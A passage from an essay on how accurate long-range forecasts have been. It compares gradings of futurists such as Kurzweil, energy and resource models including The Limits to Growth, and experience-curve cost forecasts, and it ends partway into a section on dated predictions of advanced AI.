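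The two studies have no forecaster in common, so both verdicts could be right. They also scored predictions by different rules. Luu objected that Karnofsky's percentages left out the near misses. A forecaster with 40 hits, 40 misses and 20 near misses scores 50% if the near misses are left out and 40% if they count as misses. Luu also thought some predictions Arb had marked as unambiguously right could never have been wrong. One was only that society "may well" make full use of the computer's power to foster creativity.

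Arb acknowledged that the predictions were usually very vague, and that almost none named a technology, the level it would reach and the year it would get there. Arb's scores therefore mostly measure whether something like the prediction happened, while Luu's measure whether the whole prediction came true on time.

Graders can disagree even when they use the same scale. Spicer had a language model find and grade the predictions in one newspaper article by Asimov. Ten of the predictions it found matched ones that Arb had graded, and it gave seven of those the same score as Arb.

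### Five gradings of Kurzweil

Several people have graded Kurzweil's predictions, with very different results. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) reviewed 147 predictions he made in the 1990s. He judged 115 entirely correct and 12 more essentially correct, meaning they were off by a year or two, for a total of 127, or 86%.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University, recruited volunteers to grade 172 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 from *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). They could mark each one true, weakly true, weakly false or false, or say they couldn't decide. Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) reports the marks of nine volunteers and those of a separate group who took part through the website Youtopia. In 2020 Armstrong had 34 volunteers grade 105 predictions for 2019 from the same book. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions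 for 2019?* gives the results.

| Grader | Predictions | What counted as correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 from the 1990s | Correct, or off by a year or two | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | True or weakly true | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | The same 172 | True or weakly true | 30% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 for 2019 | True or weakly true | 24% |
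| Luu | 59 on a Wikipedia list | True as written | 7% |

The results in the table come from different samples as well as different rules, so the rules alone may not explain the gaps between them. Luu used a Wikipedia list that one of Kurzweil's business partners had cited in support of the 86%. The list included predictions for several years but omitted Kurzweil's 1990 prediction that a computer would beat the best human chess player by 2000, which came true in 1997. Luu passed 4 of the 59 predictions, and wrote that someone who included a few borderline cases might pass 7 of 62. The cleanest comparison is between Armstrong's two groups of volunteers, who scored the same predictions for 2009 on the same scale and still ended up 12 points apart.

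The share of predictions graded true also depends on how the grader divides up the text. Kurzweil predicted that drivers would use intelligent roads for long journeys, though most local roads would still be conventional. A volunteer marked the intelligent roads false and the conventional roads true. Counted as two predictions, the passage scores 50%, although the true one said only that most local roads would stay the same. Many of the successes Luu found were similarly safe. One was that a lot of people would have cochlear implants in 2019, which required only that a slow, steady increase continue.

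Luu also argued that the volunteers' marks for 2019 overstated Kurzweil's accuracy. The volunteers chose "true" 12% of the time, but when Luu averaged the marks for each prediction, only 3 of the 105 came out closest to "true". This result is less damaging than it seems, because averaging pulls every disputed prediction towards the middle of the scale. Averaging also reduces the share of clearly false predictions, from 52% of the marks to 32 of the 105 predictions (30%).

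Only Kurzweil's own grading made a separate allowance for errors in timing, and it allowed for just a year or two. None of the five gradings shows how many predictions came true later than that. Kurzweil expected telephones to translate conversations in the early 2000s. Luu marked this wrong because translation software was very poor in 2010, but phones on sale today can translate calls live. Other failed predictions got the direction right but the size badly wrong. In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. In the United States it was rising by about 0.2 years a year at the time, and the rate never came close to his figure.

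Grading Kurzweil's predictions again later could show what kind of error he makes. The predictions he made in 1999 for 2019 should look mostly right in 2029 if he is always about ten years early, or in 2039 if everything takes twice as long as he expects. If they still look wrong in 2039, he was wrong about more than the dates.

### The broad picture

Luu could hardly score John Naisbitt and Alvin Toffler, two of the most famous names on his list, because they wrote so vaguely. In *Megatrends* (1982), Naisbitt tracked social change by measuring how much space newspapers gave to each subject. In *Future Shock* (1970), Toffler warned that change was accelerating so fast that it would make people ill. Both mostly described directions. Luu thought Naisbitt gave a fairly good impression of where the world was heading, for instance from an industrial to an information society, although his one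 concrete prediction in the part Luu read was wrong. Luu thought Toffler had "an incredible knack" for choosing trends that were about to stop. Toffler expected economic growth to keep doubling people's possessions every 15 years, and he predicted settlements in the ocean long before 2000.

So even a sympathetic reader can find a vague directional forecaster wrong. But the vagueness makes such judgements hard to check, since another reader might judge the same two books differently.

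Dixon did well on the broad picture too, although only 10% of his predictions were right as written. In 1998 he correctly predicted that telephone lines would get cheaper, but he wrongly concluded that homes would have many of them by 2005, partly because he didn't think through how mobile phones would change what people wanted.

Luu scored one forecaster, the programmer Steve Yegge, on both the particulars and the direction of his predictions. In 2004 Yegge published nine predictions about computing, mostly for the next five to ten years. He got 4.5 out of 9 (50%) for the predictions as written, and between 7 and 8 (78% to 89%) with credit for being "directionally correct". Nine predictions by one man are very little evidence, and a grader who gives credit for direction after the event can be generous without noticing. Yegge himself thought that readers had been too generous to him.

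Luu was most impressed by memos that Bill Gates, Nathan Myhrvold and other Microsoft executives wrote in the 1990s. They foresaw that the web browser would become a platform for other programs and matter more than any operating system. The memos gave too few dates for Luu to score them strictly, but he thought their general vision was about as accurate as Yegge's and much more ambitious. He attributed this to the executives' detailed knowledge of the technology. But their colleague Steve Ballmer, who had equally good information, wrongly said in 2007 that the iPhone had no chance of winning a significant share of the market.

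### Forecasts for a fixed year

Some researchers have avoided the problem of vagueness by grading lists of forecasts for a single year. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of a hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had a panel of technologists and futurists grade the list. The panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts to be "good and timely", a grade that covers both whether the innovation happened and whether it happened on time. If "very likely" means at least an 80% chance, Kahn and Wiener should have got about 80 or more right, so they were badly overconfident.

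In computers and communication, however, about 80% of the innovations passed. No other field scored much above 50%. Albright attributes this to trends already visible in 1967, when computers were getting steadily more capable and cheaper. Kahn and Wiener could do well there by assuming that the trends would continue, without a deep theory of their causes. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, also looked back at 1960s futurology, and argued that electronics was one extraordinary sector that had misled people into exaggerating how fast everything else was changing.

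In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) found a similar gap in a more recent sample. They collected 81 forecasts of military technology for about 2020 from works published between 1991 and 2000. Ten senior US Army scientists graded each forecast from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true"). The overall average was 0.76, with forecasts about sensors, cyber warfare and command systems averaging 0.87 and those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaging 0.65.

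This score mainly measures whether a technology existed by the forecast deadline. A forecast counted as entirely true if anyone in any developed country had built and tested a complete working system, or was selling one or using one even experimentally. Kott and Perconti didn't require armies to have adopted the technology widely, because adoption depends on wars and politics as well as on engineering.

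Their rule also counts a forecast as correct if the technology arrived early. One forecast, from a book published in 2000, was that a drone would carry a laser for guiding weapons to a target. The US Air Force had already fitted one to a Predator drone in 1999. The forecast was correct for 2020, but it is no evidence of the author's ability to predict twenty years ahead.

Kott and Perconti also counted the forecasts that had pointed to a promising direction for research, even if nobody had built the system yet. By this measure, which required significant advances and active investment in the area, 72 of the 81 forecasts (89%) were right. That is a weak test of a direction, because nuclear fusion would have passed it in every decade since the 1950s without producing any commercial electricity. It also works poorly for forecasts that something would not happen. The list includes one prediction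 that aircraft would carry lasers able to destroy other aircraft and another that neither aircraft nor ground vehicles would have laser weapons, and active research on lasers can't make both right.

A smaller study is a fairer test of whether forecasters can predict which developments will happen. Kott and Perconti describe a 1981 panel that considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions (72%) had turned out right. Because the panel said "yes" and "no" equally often, a panel with no skill would get half right on average, however many of the developments took place. Coin tosses would get 13 or more right about one time in twenty, so the panel probably had some skill.

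Without that balance, a forecaster can score well by always giving the same answer. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his public bets, and Luu points out that Caplan usually bets against people who expect something dramatic. This is a good way to win bets, but a forecaster who relies on it will never predict a big change until it is already very likely.

### Whether and when

A 2013 study by Fye and colleagues provides the clearest evidence on dates. They examined forecasts that named a year for an event, and counted one as successful if the event came early or late by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the named year. A forecast made in 1990 for 2010 would succeed if the event happened between 2004 and 2016. About 38% of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, but only 14% of longer-range ones did.

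The ratio of Kott and Perconti's 76% to this 14% doesn't measure how much better forecasters are at saying whether something will happen than when, because the two samples cover different technologies and the scoring rules are lenient in different ways. Fye and colleagues accepted events that came somewhat late. Kott and Perconti did not, but they accepted events that came much too early.

New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) summarises research by Fye and colleagues, who found that only two of nine features of a forecast, its method and its time horizon, had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods, such as extrapolating data, did better than qualitative ones. But the experts, whose forecasts came from judgement, often named events that later occurred. Since a forecast had to be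 close to the right year to count as accurate, it appears that experts were fairly good at predicting what would happen, and that quantitative methods were better at predicting when.

This fits the idea that a forecaster can have good reasons for predicting a direction but none for predicting a date. This doesn't prove the idea, because people use numerical methods mainly where they already have a trend to extrapolate, and events of that kind may be easier to date anyway. "Qualitative" here also describes the forecaster's method rather than how coarse the prediction was, and all of these forecasts had dates.

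*Futurism's Track Record*, a post on LessWrong, reports the impression that futurists were much better than educated opinion at judging what would become technically possible, but were often too optimistic about when. They also showed little ability to predict how a technology would change society or which working inventions people would want to buy. This impression came from tracking down many old predictions and reading histories of invention. The post says that a systematic survey would be nice but expensive.

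No study described here tests the whole claim. Fye and colleagues come closest because they cover feasibility and dates, but they don't cover social consequences. Albright's panel gave a single grade for whether a forecast came true and when, as Arb and Luu did in most cases. Kott and Perconti deliberately left out forecasts about how wars would be fought, though they thought many of those had been exceptionally prescient.

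Most graders also exclude the forecasts that would matter most for judging directions. Kott and Perconti dropped a forecast of a "growing role of information" in warfare because it was too vague to assess. They also excluded a 1992 study, which they called insightful, because it gave no year. Those exclusions were sensible for their purpose, but the forecast about information was directional, and probably one of the most successful of the decade.

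Futurists may seem good at judging what is feasible partly because undated claims can come true but can hardly ever be proved wrong. The post's author recognised that many cases were still open, and judged them partly by whether expert opinion had since moved towards the futurists. This is a reasonable guide, but experts moved away from Arrhenius's view for half a century before returning to it.

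### Directions that turned out wrong

Futurists were often wrong about the direction as well as the date, including in some cases where the direction looked safe.

Travel had been getting faster for more than a century when Toffler wrote *Future Shock*. He listed top speeds of 100 miles an hour in the 1880s, 400 in 1938, 800 by 1958 and 4,000 soon afterwards, and invited readers to extrapolate. Boeing also expected airliners to get faster. It put the 747's cockpit above the main deck so that airlines could convert the aircraft into a freighter once passengers had moved to supersonic planes.

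Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976, so anyone who had predicted only that supersonic airliners would exist was right. But airlines flew just 14 of them, at fares few people could afford, and none has carried passengers faster than sound since 2003. Airliners today cruise no faster than those of the 1960s. Concorde burned too much fuel, and its sonic boom kept it from flying at full speed over most populated land.

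This case also counts against using agreement between rivals to check whether support for a direction is lopsided. In the 1960s the American, British, French and Soviet governments agreed on very little, but they all paid to develop supersonic airliners.

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said it was not too much to expect that the next generation would have electricity "too cheap to meter". Nuclear plants now produce roughly a tenth of the world's electricity, but in the United States the inflation-adjusted cost of building one rose several-fold between the late 1960s and the 1980s. Builders' growing experience and larger reactors should have made power cheaper, but safety requirements multiplied and construction took longer. As with lithium, some forces pushed the price down and others pushed it up, and a forecaster who considered only the engineering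 would have predicted a fall instead of a rise.

In 1981 Gerard O'Neill, a physicist at Princeton University, concluded that earlier futurists had failed because they expected too much social change and too little technological change, and that spaceflight in particular had come sooner than they expected. So he predicted that by about 2010 there would be many colonies in space, with many more under construction every year, and a fleet of reusable vehicles that could take several hundred million people a year there and back. In 2010 the only people living in space were the crew of about six on the International Space Station.

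O'Neill also had a theory of which inventions people can safely predict. He argued that someone could have foreseen the car before the petrol engine was invented, because a steam engine could have powered it, whereas nobody could reasonably have foreseen radio. This is a good argument for predicting an outcome that several routes lead to. But Luu could find no convincing reason in O'Neill's book to think that space colonies were like the car. Several kinds of rocket might have taken people there, but someone would still have needed a reason to pay for the trip. The book's predictions run to 2081, so the main ones are still open, and a grader who ignores dates can't yet count them as failures.

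Pessimists have made the same kind of mistake. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s and that nothing could prevent "a substantial increase in the world death rate". Ehrlich later changed "the 1970s" to "the 1970s and 1980s", but the death rate fell, so he had been wrong about the direction as well as the timing.

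Engineers were right about what they could build in supersonic travel and nuclear power, but the forecasts failed because of cost or what people would tolerate. A commenter under *Futurism's Track Record* gives the airship as an earlier example. For two centuries, people wrote that airships would capture cities and sink navies. Inventors eventually built them, but the airships were no good for either purpose.

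### Whose forecasts anyone grades

All of these studies choose from the forecasts that people still remember or can still find. Suppose a thousand people each make ten predictions by tossing a coin. About eleven will get at least nine right, and one will probably get all ten. If publishers reprint only those eleven, anyone who later grades their books will conclude that futurists are remarkably accurate.

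The Microsoft memos have this problem. Luu chose them from memory because they had seemed prescient. They became public through the case the US government brought against Microsoft because the company had grown so dominant. Executives at Novell and other rivals presumably wrote confident memos too, but no court had much reason to release them. Luu acknowledged this weakness. He had added Yegge and Microsoft only after everyone on the Wikipedia list did badly, because he wanted some good forecasters for comparison.

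Fame can also bias a sample in the other direction. People who predict that most things will stay the same are unlikely to sell many books or appear on a list of notable futurists, so the list will be full of people who predicted enormous changes and were usually wrong. This affects the Big Three less because they were famous for fiction, but editors asked them for predictions because they had vivid imaginations.

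A forecaster's own count of correct predictions is the easiest to distort. Luu notes that someone who makes 500 predictions and gets 4% right still has 20 successes to cite in their next book.

The best remedy is to choose the forecasters first and then grade the predictions they make after that. Luu says that Yegge remained accurate after Luu first noticed him, which is better evidence than the nine predictions, though Luu didn't collect the later ones systematically. For old forecasts, a researcher could take every prediction from a complete source, as a fair version of Hanson's count of unprecedented events would require. The researcher would then grade each prediction separately on whether the thing happened, when it happened, and what effects it had, with "not yet" as a possible answer.

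Even that would leave out developments that nobody predicted. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* points out that people never moved into underwater cities or commuted by helicopter, but mobile phones succeeded more than some of their own promoters expected. Missing the mobile phone doesn't lower a futurist's score in any of these studies. Kott and Perconti consider such omissions as serious as false predictions, because a country that fails to foresee an important weapon may first encounter it in an enemy's hands.

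## How precise long-range models did in energy, resources and technology costs

Energy forecasters usually give a figure and a year, so grading their forecasts takes less judgement than grading those of futurists. The last official American forecast before the 1973 oil embargo put the country's energy use in 2000 at 201 exajoules. The country used about 77 exajoules a year when the forecast appeared and 103 in 2000. *What Can History Teach Us* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) compared this forecast with several others.

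| Forecast | Published | US energy use in 2000 (exajoules) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future, medium projection | 1963 | 141 | +37% |
| Dupree and West, the official forecast | 1972 | 201 | +95% |
| Dupree, revised after the embargo | 1975 | 172 | +67% |
| Hudson and Jorgenson | 1979 | 168 | +63% |

The US Department of Energy collected dozens of forecasts of energy use during the 1970s, and actual use was at the very bottom of their range. Dupree and West had assumed that energy use would keep growing by 3.6% a year, much as it had for two decades, but it grew by about 1%. Over 28 years, that difference of about 2.5 percentage points compounds to a factor of two.

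Every forecast in the table correctly predicted that energy use would rise, but that was little help to power companies, which had to decide how many plants to build. They ordered many nuclear plants based on high forecasts of demand and low forecasts of cost, and by the 1980s new orders had stopped.

Some forecasters got the right figure for the wrong reasons. The 1963 study by Resources for the Future, a research institute, was about right on energy use in 1980, but only because it had expected too little growth in the 1960s and too much in the 1970s. The physicist Amory Lovins came closest for 2000, with a scenario meant to show that the country could manage on much less energy. Judged only by its total, the scenario was almost exact, but it had the direction wrong. It showed energy use falling by then, while actual use had risen from 87 exajoules in 1990 to 103. It also had renewable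 sources supplying 26% of the total, but they supplied 7%.

The energy scientist Vaclav Smil, who published a review of such forecasts in 2000, doubts that anyone can do much better. *Energy Futures*, a review of one of his books in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes his advice to "abandon all detailed quantitative point forecasts", such as a figure for total demand in 20 years.

### "Insights, not numbers"

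Many modellers agree with Smil about the figures but still defend the models. In 1976 Stanford University set up the Energy Modeling Forum, where several teams work on the same question and compare their results. Huntington, Weyant and Sweeney (1982), in *Modeling for insights, not numbers*, described the forum's first seven studies and cited the view that policy models should mainly provide insights, and that a preoccupation with detailed numbers had kept the models from influencing decisions. Huntington (2021), in *Model Evaluation for Policy Insights*, still recommends using models to learn how a system works, but warns that they usually assume it will keep working the same way.

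A wrong assumption can spoil a model's insights as well as its numbers. The economists Edward Hudson and Dale Jorgenson assumed an oil price of about $25 a barrel and an electricity price of about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, both close to the actual prices in 2000. Their figure for energy use was still more than 60% too high, so the mistake must have been elsewhere in the model. Other researchers found that models of this type give the right total for 2000 only if energy costs several times what it really did. According to *Improving Prediction of Energy Futures*, in Issues in Science and Technology, modellers had underestimated how fast technology would save energy, and so wrongly assumed that the economy would cut its energy use only if energy costs were much higher.

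The forum's first study produced a better one. It examined whether using less energy would severely damage the economy. William Hogan and Alan Manne compared the economy to a stew made from one elephant and one rabbit, which will taste mostly of elephant. Energy was the rabbit, at only about 4% of the value of American output, so a 1% cut in energy use should reduce output by about 0.04%.

The effect of a large cut in energy use depends on how easily firms can replace energy with labour and equipment. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is 0 if replacement is impossible. In a standard textbook model with a 4% energy share, halving energy use reduces output by 4% if the elasticity is 0.5, by 11% if it is 0.2 and by 29% if it is 0.1. The insight therefore holds only if replacement is easy enough. American data from 1973 to 2000 support it, since output more than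 doubled while energy use rose by less than a third.

Huntington and colleagues explained the key insights of each study with a simplified framework. This is a sensible precaution, because an insight that needs only a few lines of algebra doesn't depend on thousands of doubtful inputs. The size of a large model can make it hard to see how little the model adds. Craig and colleagues describe a visiting scholar, Will Keepin, who used a hand calculator and some of the main assumptions of a multimillion-dollar energy study to reproduce its results almost exactly. He concluded that the study's projections were opinion rather than analysis.

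### *The Limits to Growth*

*The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and two colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the most famous attempt to draw insight from a numerical model. Their model, World3, tracked population, industry, food, pollution and non-renewable resources from 1900 to 2100. They expected that if existing trends continued, growth would end within a hundred years, most probably in a sudden decline of population and industry.

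Two feedback loops drive the growth. More people have more children, and more factories produce more machines for building factories. Industry uses up minerals and fuel, and as the best deposits run out, extracting the rest takes a growing share of the machinery. Eventually industry can't replace its worn-out factories, so it shrinks, and food production and medicine decline with it. Delays make the fall steeper. For example, pollution harms people years after factories release it, so growth continues past the level the planet can support, which the MIT team called overshoot.

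*The Limits to Growth* printed its graphs without vertical scales and kept the dates vague, because the modelers trusted the shapes of the curves but not the numbers. When they doubled the resources in the model, industry grew for longer, and then pollution brought it down instead of resource depletion.

A formula from the book helps to explain why they thought the size of the stock hardly mattered. If a resource would last s years at today's rate of use, and use grows at a rate r, it lasts

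T = ln(1 + rs) / r

World3 started with enough resources to last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. If use grows by 3% a year, they last 71 years, and doubling the stock extends that to only 92. But the result is very sensitive to the growth rate of use. If use shrinks by 0.4% a year or more, the original stock never runs out. The forecast of depletion therefore depends on whether better technology and substitutes can reduce the use of scarce resources faster than economic growth increases it.

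In a 1973 paper called *World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data*, the economist William Nordhaus criticized Jay Forrester's model, on which the MIT team had based World3. He objected that Forrester hadn't estimated his equations from statistics and had left out technical progress and the way rising prices make people switch to other materials. He also thought the model had the wrong sign for the effect of wealth on birth rates, which had fallen as countries grew richer. Forrester and two colleagues replied that Nordhaus had taken one equation by itself and compared it with data in which several things changed at once.

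Craig and colleagues report that the tendency to collapse disappeared when modellers allowed for innovation and substitution. The MIT team had also tried better technology, but mostly as one-off improvements, such as cutting pollution per unit of output to a quarter. Exponential growth soon cancels a one-off gain, but continual improvement may keep pace with that growth. The two sides disagreed about whether progress would continue, and neither could settle this with a model that took the answer as an input.

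Later researchers have compared World3's runs with what happened. Graham Turner found in 2008 that data for 1970 to 2000 matched the standard run, which assumes business as usual, better than two more optimistic runs. In 2021 Gaya Herrington used a newer version of the model and more recent data. The closest matches were a run with doubled resources, which ends in collapse, and a run with very rapid technical progress, which ends in a milder decline. In 2023 Arjuna Nebel and colleagues adjusted the model's parameters to fit the data better and still got overshoot and collapse, with the decline beginning soon.

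None of this is strong evidence for a collapse, because the economy grows before the turning point whether or not a collapse follows. Suppose that industry grows by 3% a year and starts with a 250-year stock of resources. After 50 years, output is 4.5 times as high and 46% of the stock is gone. Output would also be 4.5 times as high if resources were unlimited. Growth statistics would be the same in both cases, so matching them for 50 years provides almost no information about whether a collapse will follow.

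If the mechanism behind the standard run is right, extracting resources should become more expensive well before industry shrinks. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress*, note that coal costs about the same after inflation as it did in 1890, and that oil and gas show no trend either. This is some evidence against the standard run, but it isn't decisive, because better machinery can offset the decline of deposits for a long time.

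In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons made a related argument, that British coal output couldn't keep growing. He was right, and output peaked in 1913. But Britain did not decline along with its coal mines as he had feared, because oil and other technologies took over.

### Experience curves

Forecasters have done much better with the cost of manufactured goods. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of making aircraft falls by a fixed share each time cumulative output, the total number ever built, doubles. In symbols,

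C = C₀ × (X / X₀)^(−b)

where C₀ is the cost when cumulative output is X₀, and C is the cost when it reaches X. The learning rate, which is the share by which each doubling reduces the cost, is 1 − 2^(−b).

*Probabilistic Techno-Economic Assessment of Medium-Scale Photoelectrochemical Fuel Generation Plants* gives a learning rate of 25% for silicon solar modules over the past 40 years, which makes b about 0.42. Suppose modules cost 20 cents a watt when the world has made 1,000 gigawatts of them. After three more doublings, at 8,000 gigawatts, they should cost 20 × 0.75³, or 8.4 cents a watt. At the 32% learning rate seen from 2006 to 2020, they should cost 6.3 cents.

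Like the formula for climate sensitivity, this one gives the size of the change for each doubling but not when each doubling will happen. The three doublings take about 9 years if cumulative output grows by 25% a year, and about 22 years if it grows by 10% a year.

Moore's law, a rival to Wright's, leaves out production and assumes that cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six laws on 62 technologies and found that Wright's gave the best forecasts, though Farmer and Lafond describe Wright's and Moore's as roughly tied. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (2017) found that forecasts from the two laws usually err in the same direction and by a similar amount. This is expected if output grows steadily, because production then doubles at regular intervals and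 both laws predict the same costs.

The choice between the two laws matters more for policy. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) used experience curves to forecast the costs of solar, wind, batteries and hydrogen production, and concluded that replacing fossil fuels quickly would probably save trillions of dollars compared with keeping them. Part of the case for speed is that building more makes the equipment cheaper. If costs fell with time regardless of how much was built, waiting would bring the same cost reductions. Accurate cost forecasts can't show which law is causal when both laws produce nearly the same forecasts.

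For a new technology, it may be unclear what counts as a doubling. Electrolysers, which make hydrogen from water, have an estimated learning rate of 18% per doubling of cumulative capacity. Suppose the world has 1 gigawatt of them, including 0.1 gigawatts of a new type, and then adds 9 gigawatts of the new type. The new type's cost falls by 48% if its makers learn from all electrolysers, and by 73% if they learn only from their own type. *The structure of technological learning* warns that equally defensible choices of this kind can produce materially different forecasts from the same learning rate.

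### How far ahead the trend is useful

Farmer and Lafond tested how well forecasters could have predicted technology costs from past costs alone. For every possible year in the records of 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer, they took six years of data up to that year and assumed that the cost would keep changing at its average rate over that period. This produced 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead.

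Their model treats the logarithm of the cost as a random walk, in which each year adds the average change plus a random shock that never wears off. Errors grow because the shocks accumulate, and because a few years of data give only a rough estimate of the average. For a forecast τ years ahead based on m yearly changes, the mean squared error grows in proportion to

τ + τ² / m

When a forecast is based on five yearly changes, its typical error should be about nine times as large after 20 years as after one. Farmer and Lafond found that real errors grew at nearly this rate, after they allowed for unusually good years tending to follow each other.

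They then used 33 years of solar prices to forecast the price of a module in 2030. Modules cost 82 cents a watt in 2013, and the middle of the forecast for 2030 is about 15 cents in 2013 dollars. By their formula, the 95% range runs from about 2 cents to $1.18, a factor of about eight either way. So even this carefully tested model left the size of the change uncertain, although it gave a 95% chance that modules would cost less in 2030 than in 2013. By late 2024, Chinese manufacturers were selling modules for about 10 cents a watt, well below the middle of the forecast for that year but inside its range.

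The test is much weaker evidence on whether forecasters could have predicted the direction. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly, including nuclear power, whose costs rose steeply. A forecaster in 1970 couldn't have known which ones to drop. Costs fell significantly for 53 of the 66, or 80%, so guessing that costs would fall was usually safe, though the list covers only technologies for which someone had kept records.

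### Experts, simple models and complex models

In 2021 Jing Meng and three colleagues compared this kind of extrapolation with expert judgement in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They checked forecasts for six energy technologies against actual costs in 2019. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from CMCC, one of the institutes involved, adds that the middle of the models' forecasts was also closer for five of the six technologies.

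For five of the six technologies, costs fell faster than either the experts or the models predicted, probably because government policies and markets had changed the whole energy sector. The six technologies are related and the forecasts covered at most ten years, so the results are close to a single test. The researchers warned against concluding that models always beat experts.

Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) say in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that reviews of past forecasts often find experts seriously overconfident. Experts may do better when asked for a rough comparison instead of a cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a design is and how much each buyer needs to customise it. Researchers then look up the learning rates of older technologies with similar ratings. In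 tests on solar and wind power, the resulting ranges overlapped with 83% to 100% of the actual costs.

In a 2013 study, Fye and colleagues found that quantitative methods were better at predicting when an event would happen, and experts were better at predicting whether it would. They also found that forecasters were about as likely to expect events too late as too early.

More elaborate models don't seem to help. In 2015 Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong reviewed 32 papers that compared simple forecasting methods with complex ones. None found, on balance, that complexity made forecasts more accurate, and in the 25 papers that measured the difference, it increased errors by an average of 27%. Armstrong had recommended simple methods for decades, and few of the comparisons looked decades ahead, but energy forecasts also suggest that complexity doesn't help. According to *Empirically grounded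 technology forecasts and the energy transition*, large models of the energy system and the climate assumed that solar costs would fall by 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020. They actually fell by about 15% a year. Over ten years, the assumed rate gives a 23% fall and the actual rate an 80% fall. Many of these models also set a minimum cost for solar power, and actual costs repeatedly fell below it.

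Simple forecasts can still be badly wrong when a trend ends. The 1972 forecast of energy use was the simplest in the table and had the largest error.

### When a steady trend breaks

To decide when to trust a model, Craig and colleagues borrow a test from RAND Corporation analysts James Hodges and James Dewar. People must be able to observe the system being modeled and collect plenty of accurate data about it. Its structure must also stay the same over time and when conditions outside the model change. Satellite orbits pass the test, but long-range energy use fails it because the structure of an economy changes.

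This suggests trusting a trend when the record is long and steady and the causes behind it haven't changed. American energy use broke from its trend after 1972, although it had seemed to meet these conditions. It had grown fairly steadily for more than two decades, closely in step with the economy. Farmer and Lafond's formula allows for sudden changes of the size they found in technology costs, so it gives a wider range than most forecasters of the time did. Yet it gives the actual outcome in 2000 a chance of only one or two per cent when applied to American energy use up to 1972. A forecaster couldn't have anticipated the break from the record alone, only by asking what kept the trend going.

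In the 1970s, a study by the American Physical Society compared the energy people used with the minimum required by the laws of thermodynamics, and found great potential for improvement. Like Drexler's exploratory engineering, the study showed what was possible but not how much of it people would do, or when. Before the embargo, planners at the oil company Shell had developed scenarios in which a few oil-producing countries gained power over the market. When this happened, Shell was able to respond more readily, although its planners had also prepared scenarios of trouble-free growth and hadn't said which future to expect.

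Costs can also fall faster than past trends suggest. *From Sputnik to Starship* finds that the cost of reaching orbit follows an experience curve closely, but that around 2010 costs began to fall faster with each doubling. Its central forecast is a drop from about $3,800 a kilogram today to $300 in 2040, assuming that the weight launched keeps growing by 13.3% a year, the average since 2010. Someone who fitted the curve in 2009 would have expected costs to fall much more slowly.

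In the 1960s the engineer Chauncey Starr noticed that the share of American energy going into electricity had grown exponentially for decades, and he extended the trend to 50% in 2000. The actual share was 33%. A trend like this is easier to judge because a share can't exceed 100%, so its growth has to slow eventually, but Starr couldn't have worked out when from that limit alone.

In the late 1970s the California Energy Commission based an argument on a limit that was much closer to being reached. Nearly every household in the Sacramento valley had already bought an air conditioner, so the commission argued that demand for electricity to run them couldn't keep growing as it had. This was part of its case that the state's electricity demand would grow more slowly, and it did. Utilities cancelled orders for many of the power plants they had expected to need. The argument could have failed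 if people had built much larger houses or cooled them more, but the commission had identified a specific reason for the old trend to end.

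## Dated forecasts of advanced AI

People have predicted when advanced AI would arrive since the field began, and some of those dates have passed. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the field's founders, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired. They also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs. None of this had happened by 1968. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for six decades, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Simon and Newell were right that computers would do both, but each took about four times as long as they expected.

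In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec based his forecast on hardware. He used research on the retina to estimate that the brain does about 10 trillion calculations a second, and he expected a $10 million supercomputer to match that before 2010. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, puts the actual year at 2008, so Moravec was very accurate about computing power. Yudkowsky also treats 2010 as Moravec's date for human-level AI, but several people who commented on the essay disagreed. They quoted the book, where Moravec predicted that a $1,000 personal computer would have the same power by 2030 and that machines would surpass people in every important way within fifty years, or by 2038. On that reading, his main forecast is still open. On either reading, no one knew how to make computers think like a human brain when they passed his estimate of its computing power.

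### Biological Anchors

The best-known dated forecast of the early 2020s also started from the brain. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated when someone could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Ajeya Cotra was a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know how urgent it was to fund work on AI safety.

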